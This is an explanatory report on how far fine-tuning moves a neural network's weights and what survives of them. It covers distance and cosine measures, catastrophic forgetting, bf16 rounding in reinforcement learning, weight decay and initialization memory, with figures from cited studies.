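# Do fine-tuned neural networks keep their initial weights?

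## What could survive when a network is trained again

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network. It starts with the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, from earlier training and changes them to suit a new task. Whether the network "keeps" its initial weights depends on whether this means keeping the numbers themselves, the internal patterns they produce, or the abilities that depend on them.

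A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and the weight of a connection sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) adopts a definition that places the network's whole processing ability in these weights. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to the next layer. The activations of the last layer give the network's answer. A digit classifier has ten units in its last layer, one per digit, and its answer is the digit whose unit has the largest activation. Weights stay the same from one image to the next, whereas activations depend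 on the image. The pattern of activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs is its representation of those inputs.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A loss function scores the network's errors on a batch of examples. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, works back from the last layer and gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Each weight $w$ then takes a small step downhill:

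$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule contains no term for anything the network learned before. If the batch contains only pictures of clothing, only errors on clothing affect the update.

Random initialisation draws a network's starting weights from a narrow range around zero. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, used −0.02 to 0.02 for a network that classifies digits. The alternative is pretraining, in which the network first learns a broad task from plenty of data, and fine-tuning then starts from the resulting weights. Plested and Gedeon give an example with 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet dataset for pretraining and often only hundreds of labelled medical images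 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then makes far fewer updates, even with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The old output layer's labels are of no use for the new task, so the standard recipe in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) copies everything else and trains a new output layer from scratch.

An experimenter can also freeze the inherited layers, which keeps their weights unchanged, and train only the new output layer. Another textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compares freezing with fine-tuning on a small task with 30 training images. The frozen network reached 69.5% accuracy and the fine-tuned one 76.7%, so letting the old weights change helped on this task. Information about past gradients can also pass from one stage of training to the next. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that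 many optimisers keep running averages of these gradients, which an experimenter can carry over or reset.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning is one case of sequential training, in which a network learns task A and then starts from the resulting weights to learn task B. The two stages can also be equally short and narrow, and many experiments on what survives the second stage use small tasks like these.

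### Three meanings of keeping the initial weights

The claim that a network keeps its initial weights can mean that the parameter values stay close to where they started. It can also mean that the representation stays similar, so that the layers still arrange the same inputs in much the same way. A third meaning is that the network can still do the earlier task, or can quickly recover the ability to do it. In this report, "retained function" refers to this third meaning.

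Tadros and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify clothing. They used two standard datasets of small grey images, MNIST for the digits and Fashion-MNIST for ten kinds of clothing. The network takes 784 pixels as input and has two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 1,200 units each and ten output units, which makes about 2.39 million weights. The digits and the clothes share the ten outputs, so the unit that stood for "3" must also come to stand for "dress". Training on both datasets at once gave an accuracy of about 90% over all the test images. Training on one after the other gave 47%, close to the 50% that a network would score if it got every item of clothing right and every digit wrong.

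Each unit in the second hidden layer of the digit network adds up 1,200 products. If all 1,200 of its incoming weights are lowered by the same small amount, the reductions accumulate, because activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative. The sum can drop below zero for every image, and the unit then always outputs zero. If this happens to the whole layer, the network can no longer tell a 3 from a 7, although no single weight has moved far. Further training will struggle to repair the damage, since the gradient through a silent ReLU unit is also zero. So the weights can stay close to their starting values while both the representation and the ability disappear. This example is contrived, but something like it happens with plain noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found that a random update of the same size as fine-tuning wrecks a language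 model.

Now take the intact digit network again and shuffle the units of the second hidden layer, so that each takes its incoming weights to a new position, while the output layer stays as it was. About 1.44 million weights have changed places, 60% of the total, and a weight-by-weight comparison finds a large difference. Yet the layer responds to every image with the same activations in another order. A similarity score that ignores the order of units, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1, gives a perfect match. The digit answers are nonsense all the same, because the output layer now reads the wrong units. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use a permutation of this kind to argue that total forgetting, as usually measured, need not involve any loss of knowledge. A refitted output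 layer would bring the digits back. (Had the output weights moved along with the units, the network would compute exactly the same function as before, from a very different list of numbers.)

In that case the ability is unused but easy to recover. A new output layer can't restore an ability if the hidden layer no longer represents a difference that the ability depends on, such as the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9. The hidden layer can lose one small difference like this and still arrange the other digits as before, so its representation can stay similar overall even though it has lost part of the old ability.

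A network can also keep an ability after both its weights and its representation have changed. When Tadros and colleagues mixed 0.75% of the old images into the new training, overall accuracy was 83%. Training on old examples helps preserve performance on the old task, but gradient descent can still reach that performance with different weights and features. There is usually more than one way to do a task. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained two networks separately from random weights to detect diseases in chest X-rays. Both performed well, but their CKA was below 0.05 in every layer compared.

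In ordinary fine-tuning, the different kinds of retention often rise and fall together. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 48 fine-tuning runs of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ranking the runs by CKA, a measure of representation similarity, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much of the original ability they retained, with a rank correlation of 0.96. CKA is therefore a useful predictor for such runs, but this doesn't mean that behaviour can generally be inferred from how much the weights changed. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), the weights of two 120-billion-parameter language models changed by similar amounts, about three parts in 100,000, but the models' benchmark gains differed.

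### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a rapid fall in a network's performance on one task while it trains on another. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen, who wrote in 1989 that new training "may drastically disrupt performance on previously learned items", and to Ratcliff, who described it similarly in 1990. Researchers have since reported it in image classifiers, reinforcement learning and large language models.

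Tadros and colleagues built a network small enough to trace forgetting weight by weight. It had no hidden layers, and it learned to recognise two black-and-white patterns of 100 pixels, then two more. When the patterns had fewer than 12 pixels in common, it learned the second pair and could still recognise the first. With more overlap, it assigned every image to the second pair. Training on the new patterns had strengthened the connections from the shared pixels to the new outputs, so an old pattern's shared pixels activated those outputs more strongly than its distinctive pixels activated the correct one. Even so, the weights kept much of what the network had learned first. They had a positive cosine similarity to the weights of a network trained only on the first pair, meaning that the two sets still pointed partly in the same direction.

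Overwritten output weights are not needed for this to happen. Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, also trained a network on digits and then on clothing, but gave each task its own output layer. They divided the rise in the old task's loss among the individual weights, by multiplying the slope of that loss by the change in each weight at every training step and adding up the results:

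$$\Delta L_A \approx \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \theta_i}\, \Delta\theta_{ij}$$

In this formula, $L_A$ is the loss on the old task and $\Delta\theta_{ij}$ is the change in weight $i$ at step $j$. Fully connected layers contributed more of the rise in $L_A$ than the convolutional layers near the input, which apply small filters across the image. Wiewel and Yang warn against generalising from one small architecture. However, the old output layer is not used for the new task here, so the damage must come from changes to the layers that the two tasks share. After those changes, the old output layer receives activations it was never fitted to.

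A drop in accuracy on the old task can reflect different states inside the network. The output layer may have taken on new meanings while the hidden layers hardly changed. The activations may all have shifted in the same direction, so that the network no longer gives the old answers even though the differences between activations remain. Or the features that the old task needed may be gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) concludes that accuracy at a single point in training cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but brief retraining could restore it almost completely.

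This matters for interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Researchers often examine a base model, which has only been pretrained, while most people use fine-tuned versions of it. A finding about the base model applies to the fine-tuned versions only if the relevant representation survives, and it may survive in altered form. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), features identified in image classifiers after their first task were mostly readable after later training, but only once a linear map had translated the new activations back into the old arrangement. Even then, some information was missing. The same uncertainty applies to behaviour that developers have tried to train out. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes image classifiers whose accuracy on one class fell to zero after they "unlearned" it. After several of the unlearning methods, a linear classifier could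 still identify that class from the network's internal activations.

### Four networks to compare

To find out what fine-tuning preserved, it is natural to compare the network before and after. Neyshabur and colleagues use four networks of the same architecture instead of two:

| Starting weights | Before training on the new task | After training on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random network (RI) | Trained from random weights (RI-T) |
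| Pretrained | Pretrained network (P) | Fine-tuned network (P-T) |

Comparing P with P-T measures how much fine-tuning changed the network. RI gives a minimum to compare against, since even an untrained network produces different activations for different images, and a simple classifier can make some use of them. Experimenters are most tempted to leave out RI-T, because it takes an extra training run and nobody intends to use the resulting network.

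The comparison with RI-T is necessary because P and P-T can resemble each other for two reasons. P-T may have inherited a feature from pretraining, or the feature may be useful for both tasks, in which case the network would have learned it anyway. For instance, any network that learns to classify photographs is likely to develop edge detectors. RI-T was trained only on the new task, so whatever it shares with P cannot have been inherited. The resemblance between P-T and P is therefore evidence of inheritance only to the extent that it exceeds the resemblance between RI-T and P.

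On a dataset of real photographs, Neyshabur and colleagues found that the weights of the fine-tuned network (P-T) were at a distance of 165 from those of the pretrained network (P), while the weights of the network trained from scratch (RI-T) were at a distance of 797. Learning the new task evidently does not lead a randomly initialized network to the pretrained weights, so P-T is close to P because it started there. The gap does not show that fine-tuning moved the weights less than training from scratch did, because RI-T was already far from P before its first step. Comparing how far the two networks moved would require measuring each one's distance from its own starting weights.

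RI-T also provides a baseline for measuring how much pretraining helps. In the textbook example with 30 images, the fine-tuned network reached 76.7%, while the same network trained from random weights reached 63.6%.

Claims that old abilities survive need a control of the same kind. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, recovered 75.7% of a forgotten task's accuracy by fitting a new output layer to the frozen network, and took this as a sign that the knowledge had survived. But they didn't compare it with a network trained on all the tasks except that one. Hess and colleagues trained such networks on a different image dataset. The advantage of having once learned the task had shrunk to almost nothing by the end of the sequence, so most of what looked like memory there could have come from training on the other tasks.

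A fair comparison with RI-T is hard to arrange because, as Neyshabur and colleagues found, networks learn much faster from pretrained weights than from random ones. If both networks train for the same number of steps, RI-T may not have finished learning when they are compared. If both train until they stop improving, RI-T will have made many more updates. Either choice can affect the distance between the weights, so an experimenter has to decide whether to match the networks on training steps or on how fully they have trained.

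## How far the weights move

The most direct way to find out what fine-tuning preserved is to compare each weight with its value before fine-tuning. Researchers summarise the result with four measures, which can support different conclusions about the same network. Below, $W_0$ stands for a layer's weights before fine-tuning, $W_1$ for its weights afterwards, and $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$ for the weight update.

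Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|\Delta W\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta w_i)^2}$$

The distance that weights move during fine-tuning depends on how many weights there are and how large they are, so distances in different networks are hard to compare. When Altaf trained two small language models on the same kind of instruction data, the weights of the 500-million-weight model moved by 10.4 and those of the 360-million-weight model by 14.9. The relative update size, $r = \|\Delta W\| / \|W_0\|$, corrects for this by dividing the distance by the norm, or length, of the starting weights.

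Cosine similarity compares directions:

$$\cos(W_0, W_1) = \frac{\sum_i w_{0,i}\, w_{1,i}}{\|W_0\|\,\|W_1\|}$$

The cosine between the old and new weights is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Doubling every weight leaves the cosine at 1, although the relative update size is then 100%. The fourth measure is the share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

The 2.39 million starting weights of the digit classifier described earlier have a norm of about 17.9. If training changes every weight by 0.001, the distance is 1.55 and the relative update size is 8.7%. Training could produce the same distance and relative size by changing one weight in a hundred by 0.01 and leaving the rest alone. The share of unchanged weights would be 0% in the first case and 99% in the second.

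Each measure works for a single layer or for the whole network, treated as one long list of weights. Squared distances add up across layers, so layers with many weights dominate the total. The classifier's output layer holds only 0.5% of the network's weights. Replacing that layer with fresh random numbers would bring the layer's cosine to about 0 and make the digit answers nonsense, but the cosine for the whole network would still be 0.995 if the weights were at their initial scale.

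### How relative size and cosine are related

Suppose that the update is at right angles to the starting weights. The starting weights and the update are then the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new weights are the long side. By Pythagoras, $\|W_1\| = \|W_0\|\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights is

$$\cos(W_0, W_1) = \frac{\|W_0\|}{\|W_1\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

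For a relative update size of 0.098, this gives $1/\sqrt{1.0096}$, or about 0.995.

A natural first assumption is that the fine-tuning update is at right angles to the initial weights, because in a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. For a matrix of a million weights, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001 in size. Training updates aren't random, but small ones are often nearly at right angles to the initial weights too.

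The weights can change substantially even when the cosine similarity between the initial and fine-tuned weights is near 1. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an update 14% as large as the weights, and a random update slightly smaller than that is enough to ruin a language model.

### Released language models

Developers often release a base model together with an instruct model, which is the base model trained further to follow instructions. Altaf compared thirteen pairs of released models from the SmolLM2, Qwen and OLMo 2 families. The measurements cover the large matrices inside the layers but not the embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers.

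| Earlier model → later model | Relative update size | Weights with identical stored values |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M → instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M → instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B → instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B → instruct | 12.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B → instruct | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B: base → supervised tuning | 9.8% | 0.0% |
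| OLMo 2 1B: supervised → preference tuning | 0.4% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B: preference tuning → reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → code specialist | 89% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → code specialist | 92% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → mathematics specialist | 156% | 0.1% |

For the seven pairs of base and instruct models, the updates are between 1% and 13% of the size of the weights, and the cosines are all at least 0.99. By these measures the instruct models stayed close to their starting weights, although nearly every individual weight changed, most of them slightly.

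The OLMo 2 model went through three stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce example answers, preference tuning trained it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce answers that earn a reward. Nearly all the movement came from the supervised stage, which moved the weights by 9.8%, compared with 0.4% and 0.3% for the later two. If the three updates are at right angles to each other, the total movement is $\sqrt{9.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 9.8%. Altaf's direct measurement of the total change from the base model to the instruct model is within 0.1 percentage points of this.

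The specialist models had far more additional training, on code or mathematics, and their updates are about as large as the original weights or larger. Their cosines with the base models are only 0.20 to 0.60. The two code models had updates of 89% and 92%, for which the right-angle formula would give a cosine of about 0.74, so their updates must have pointed partly against the original weights and partly cancelled them. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would have this effect.

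The distance a model's weights move reveals little about what the model learned. In Altaf's own experiments, training on Wikipedia text moved a Qwen model by 12.1, while training on the same text with the words in random order moved it by 12.3. Preference tuning moved the model by 1.37 both with real preferences and with the labels swapped in a random half of the same answer pairs. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the one trained on the partly swapped labels did so 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

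### Tracing descent from weights

Two networks that start from separate random initialisations have weights with a cosine close to zero, and training them on similar data doesn't normally change this. A clearly positive cosine is therefore evidence that two models share an ancestor. Relative update size is less useful for this. Two unrelated networks with equal norms differ by about $\sqrt{2}$ times that norm, or 141%, and the mathematics specialist differs from its own base by more than that, although their cosine is still high enough to show that they are related.

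Altaf checked the cosine between the weights of each pair of models before measuring how they differed, and found that one pair was mismatched. The OLMo 2 model from the supervised stage had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of the base model across all 112 matrices. The two had started from different random weights. The developers had also published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from three further runs of the base model's training, and the last checkpoint of the third run had a cosine of 0.995 with the supervised model. The error would have been easy to miss without the cosine check, because the difference between the unrelated models had a rank profile much like that of a real fine-tuning update.

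The first two of those runs also reached a cosine of 0.991 with the supervised model. Unrelated models are therefore easy to tell apart, but the cosines for a parent and its close siblings differ by only a few thousandths. Altaf also relied on the developers' statement that only the third run led to the final model. Cosine is symmetrical, so it also can't show which of two related models came first.

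A low cosine is also weak evidence against descent if someone had a reason to disguise it. As with the digit network, they could shuffle a layer's units and the weights that read them without changing the function. Rotations offer a similar disguise in the attention layers of a language model, where one matrix $W_v$ produces values that a second matrix $W_o$ reads. For any rotation $R$,

$$(W_v R)(R^{\top} W_o) = W_v W_o$$

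so the layer's output stays the same. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, applied rotations of this kind to a Qwen model for a different purpose. A random rotation would take the cosine of both matrices close to zero.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems at first to leave most starting weights exactly as they were. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they defined to include preference tuning. Across seven training algorithms, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86% of its weights.

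Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the other weights "untouched". They tested this by repeating two training runs from the same starting weights, allowing only the weights that had changed in the original run to move. The repeated runs ended with the same values as the originals for 94.0% and 90.5% of all weights. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, slightly higher than the original 69.8%. The weights outside the subnetwork evidently didn't have to change for the model to learn the task. The way computers store weights makes it harder to say whether training had really left them unchanged.

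### Small steps and bf16 rounding

Most released language models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight:

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

The gap between neighboring bf16 values is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the gap is $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, and the nearest available value is 0.02002. A training step of 0.00001 would raise the weight to 0.02003, but the increase is less than half the gap (0.00006), so the computer rounds the result back to 0.02002. If the weight is stored only in bf16, a thousand such steps leave it unchanged, whereas in exact arithmetic they would raise it to about 0.03.

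In Altaf's first experiments, which kept the weights in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed for this reason alone. Altaf then switched to fp32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between representable values, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning systems usually avoid this outright loss by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32, which accumulates every step, and rounding it to bf16 for the copy that generates text. The seventh step of 0.00001 then carries the example weight past the halfway point, and its bf16 value changes. The number of steps needed depends mainly on the learning rate, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the gradients so that each step is roughly as large as the learning rate. At 0.00002, the rate in Altaf's supervised runs, the weight needs four steps in the same direction. At 0.000001,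 a common rate in reinforcement learning, it needs 62.

Measurements of single training steps fit this account. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied five language models from three families. Each step of reinforcement learning left about 99% of the stored bf16 weights unchanged, even though about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient.

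These hidden changes can greatly affect behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested a Qwen model on 64 logic puzzles. An fp32 copy solved 17% of the puzzles before training and 84% after one training step, while the bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. In longer runs, the accuracy of a model's master and bf16 copies could differ by 12 to 50 percentage points. A claim about how far a model's weights have moved should therefore specify which copy it refers to.

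Gao and Gao recommend rounding up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average rounded value equals the exact value, as does *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026). Small updates then change some of the bf16 weights immediately. This speeds up learning and should also lower the share of weights that stay the same from one step to the next, without any change in the training task.

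Two further results suggest that rounding explains much of the apparent sparsity. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also report that most of it disappeared when *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) used fp32, although task performance did not improve.

Even so, rounding can't explain the whole difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Over a long run, small steps in a consistent direction add up in the master copy and eventually change the bf16 weights. Zhu and colleagues counted exact changes in bf16 and still found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. One of their comparisons is fairly close to a matched control, because the two models were trained separately from the same 14-billion-parameter base and had similar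 results in mathematics. In that comparison, 68.3% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning moves most weights, but by too little to register in bf16. The OLMo 2 figures fit this well. Half the gap between adjacent bf16 values is 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight, and the last two stages changed the weights by 0.4% and 0.3% overall. Updates this small should leave many stored values unchanged, and 39% and 52% of them stayed the same in those two stages.

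Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining pattern to the pretrained model itself, which they think steers reinforcement learning towards particular weights. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding could explain some of this agreement, because the gaps between representable numbers are smaller for small weights, which makes those weights more likely to change visibly in every run.

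Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities better because it updates fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. But in their experiments, the shift in a model's output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting better than the size or sparsity of the weight change, neither of which was a consistent predictor.

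### The choice of threshold

The share of unchanged weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, the unchanged share fell from 81% to 52% in one model and from 96% to 72% in another, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% in a third. Across the twelve models they tested at the smaller threshold, the share ranged from about 50% to 88%, so "70% or more" is too high for several of them.

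A fixed threshold mainly affects small weights. Below about 0.002, the gap between neighbouring bf16 values is less than 0.00001, so a weight can move to a new stored value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It has moved by about 134 gaps, but the fixed threshold misses the change. They use a relative threshold instead:

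$$|w_1 - w_0| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w_0|, |w_1|)$$

Two different bf16 values always differ by more than this, so only identical values pass as unchanged.

A high threshold for counting weights as different can make two models look identical. When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the subnetwork, all the weights matched the original run once they raised the threshold to 0.0001. But the learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far. Much of the match could be due to how little the weights moved in either run.

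### Differences between layers

Layers closer to the input often change less than later ones. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, trained three kinds of image classifier from random weights and measured how much each layer changed during every pass through the data. They divided the sum of the absolute changes in a layer's weights by the sum of its absolute weights before the pass. On a hard task with 100 classes, the changes generally grew from the early layers to the late ones. Easier tasks produced exceptions. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the last layers changed least, perhaps because the task didn't require them to do much.

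These results may not apply directly to fine-tuning, because the networks started from random weights. The measure also adds up movement rather than recording the distance from the initial weights, so a layer whose weights swing back and forth can show a large change on every pass and still end up close to where it began.

In language models the pattern is less regular. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of unchanged weights in nearly all layers after reinforcement learning. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the activations and hardly changed. Rounding could also explain this. Normalisation weights usually start at 1, where the gaps between bf16 values are wide. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of exactly 1 needs more than 1,900 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

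In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) ranked attention matrices by how much fine-tuning reorganises them. They compared the pattern of distances among each matrix's rows before and after training in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ranking depended on the model, and no rule based on matrix type held for all three. Within one model, however, a ranking from one task was useful for deciding which matrices to freeze on another.

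They also calculated the average percentage change of the individual weights in each matrix. This differs from the relative update size, which divides one total by another. A weight that grows from 0.000001 to 0.00001 changes by 900%, and a few weights like that can dominate the average while adding almost nothing to the distance.

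## How the training recipe decides what remains of the starting weights

How far training moves a network's weights depends heavily on the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, batch size and any penalty on large weights. Some combinations of these can't move the weights far, whatever the data, while others remove almost everything the starting weights contributed.

### Weight decay

Developers of language models usually apply weight decay through AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step:

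$$w_k = (1-\eta_k\lambda)\,w_{k-1} - \eta_k\,g_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $g_k$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it. The first step multiplies the starting weight $w_0$ by $1-\eta_1\lambda$, the second multiplies the result by $1-\eta_2\lambda$, and so on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write out the result for a whole training run. The final weight is a multiple of the starting weight plus a weighted sum of all the gradient updates. After $K$ steps, the coefficient of the starting weight is

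$$c_K = \prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\eta_k\lambda) \approx \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\Big)$$

The approximation works because $1-x$ is very close to $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is small.

A fine-tuning run might last 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a typical value for language models. The exponent is $0.1 \times 0.00001 \times 3{,}000 = 0.003$, so 99.7% of each starting weight remains. A pretraining run might use the same weight decay with a learning rate of 0.0003 for 500,000 steps. The exponent is then 15, so about 3 parts in 10 million remain.

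Most recipes lower the learning rate during training. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average rate then gives a good approximation of how much of the starting weights remains. If the pretraining rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero, the exponent is 7.5 and about one part in 1,800 remains. This is still very little, but far more than if the rate had stayed at 0.0003.

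*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) treats the weights as a moving average of past updates, in which old contributions fade over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This timescale is a million steps for the fine-tuning run, which stops after 3,000, and about 33,000 steps for the pretraining run, which lasts 15 times that long.

Bordt and colleagues calculated the coefficients for three real training recipes. In a language model with 124 million weights, the random initialisation still contributed visibly at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, even the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to almost nothing. The updates from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's training had too, if its developers used a weight decay of 0.1.

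A weight can stay close to its starting value even when its coefficient is near zero. Suppose a pretrained weight is 0.02 and that value also suits the new task. Gradient updates will replace whatever weight decay removes, so after long enough training the weight will still be 0.02 although its coefficient is close to zero. The starting weights can also still influence the result, because the gradient at each step depends on the current weights. The start therefore affects the first update, which affects the second, and so on. Bordt and colleagues make the same point about early training data.

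Some evidence suggests that random starts leave lasting traces of this kind. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have strong and arbitrary preferences for certain words or word fragments, which depend on the random starting weights. They trained one such network for a single pass over a collection of web text and compared its last hidden layer with that of the untrained network, using 10,000 random sequences as input. The correlation was small, but generally higher than for a network trained from a different random start. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), the starting weights clearly influenced the text that models produced early in training, but this influence gradually declined.

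### How far Adam can move a weight

In the fine-tuning example, weight decay takes only 0.00006 off a weight of 0.02. Any larger change has to come from the gradient updates, and the recipe limits those too, because each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate. If all 3,000 steps push a weight in the same direction, it moves by

$$3{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.03$$

If the signs of the steps are random, most of the movement cancels out. The typical distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps:

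$$\sqrt{3{,}000} \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0005$$

For a weight of 0.02, these distances are 150% and about 3% of its starting value. Gradients from different batches point partly in the same direction, so a real run should fall between the two. The instruct models whose updates were 1% to 13% of the size of their weights are much closer to the lower figure, although their recipes varied.

A network may stay close to its starting weights because its training budget was small. A small budget would limit movement even if the labels were meaningless, and a Qwen model did move about as far when it trained on shuffled text as on the original. To claim that a network stayed close because its old weights were useful, an experimenter would need to show that the recipe could have moved them much further. One check is to keep training at the same learning rate and see whether the distance levels off.

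### Initialization memory

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested how the training recipe affects the influence of the random starting weights. They trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They drew the starting weights at random in the usual way, then multiplied them by a scale factor that they varied from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps. The rest of the recipe stayed the same, and they repeated each main run with ten random seeds.

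Their measure, "initialization memory", is the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales for the starting weights. A large difference means that the trained network still depends on the size of its starting weights. The table gives results for a nine-layer network trained on batches of 128 images. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates the weights without Adam's rescaling. An L2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and under plain SGD this has the same effect as weight decay.

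| Recipe | Initialization memory (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.001, L2 penalty 0.01 | 18.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, L2 penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe: SGD, learning rate 0.1, momentum, weight decay, altered copies of images | 0.0 |

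With slow SGD, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Average accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% at every scale, so fitting the data was not enough to remove the influence of the starting weights. Das and colleagues extended training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000, but the difference stayed at about 26 points. They ran this test only once per setting, but they would probably have noticed a change large enough to matter.

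Raising the learning rate to 0.01 or adding the L2 penalty had a modest effect on its own, but doing both nearly eliminated the difference. Adam greatly reduced it without any penalty. The standard recipe removed the difference and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%, although Das and colleagues tested that recipe only at the two extreme scales.

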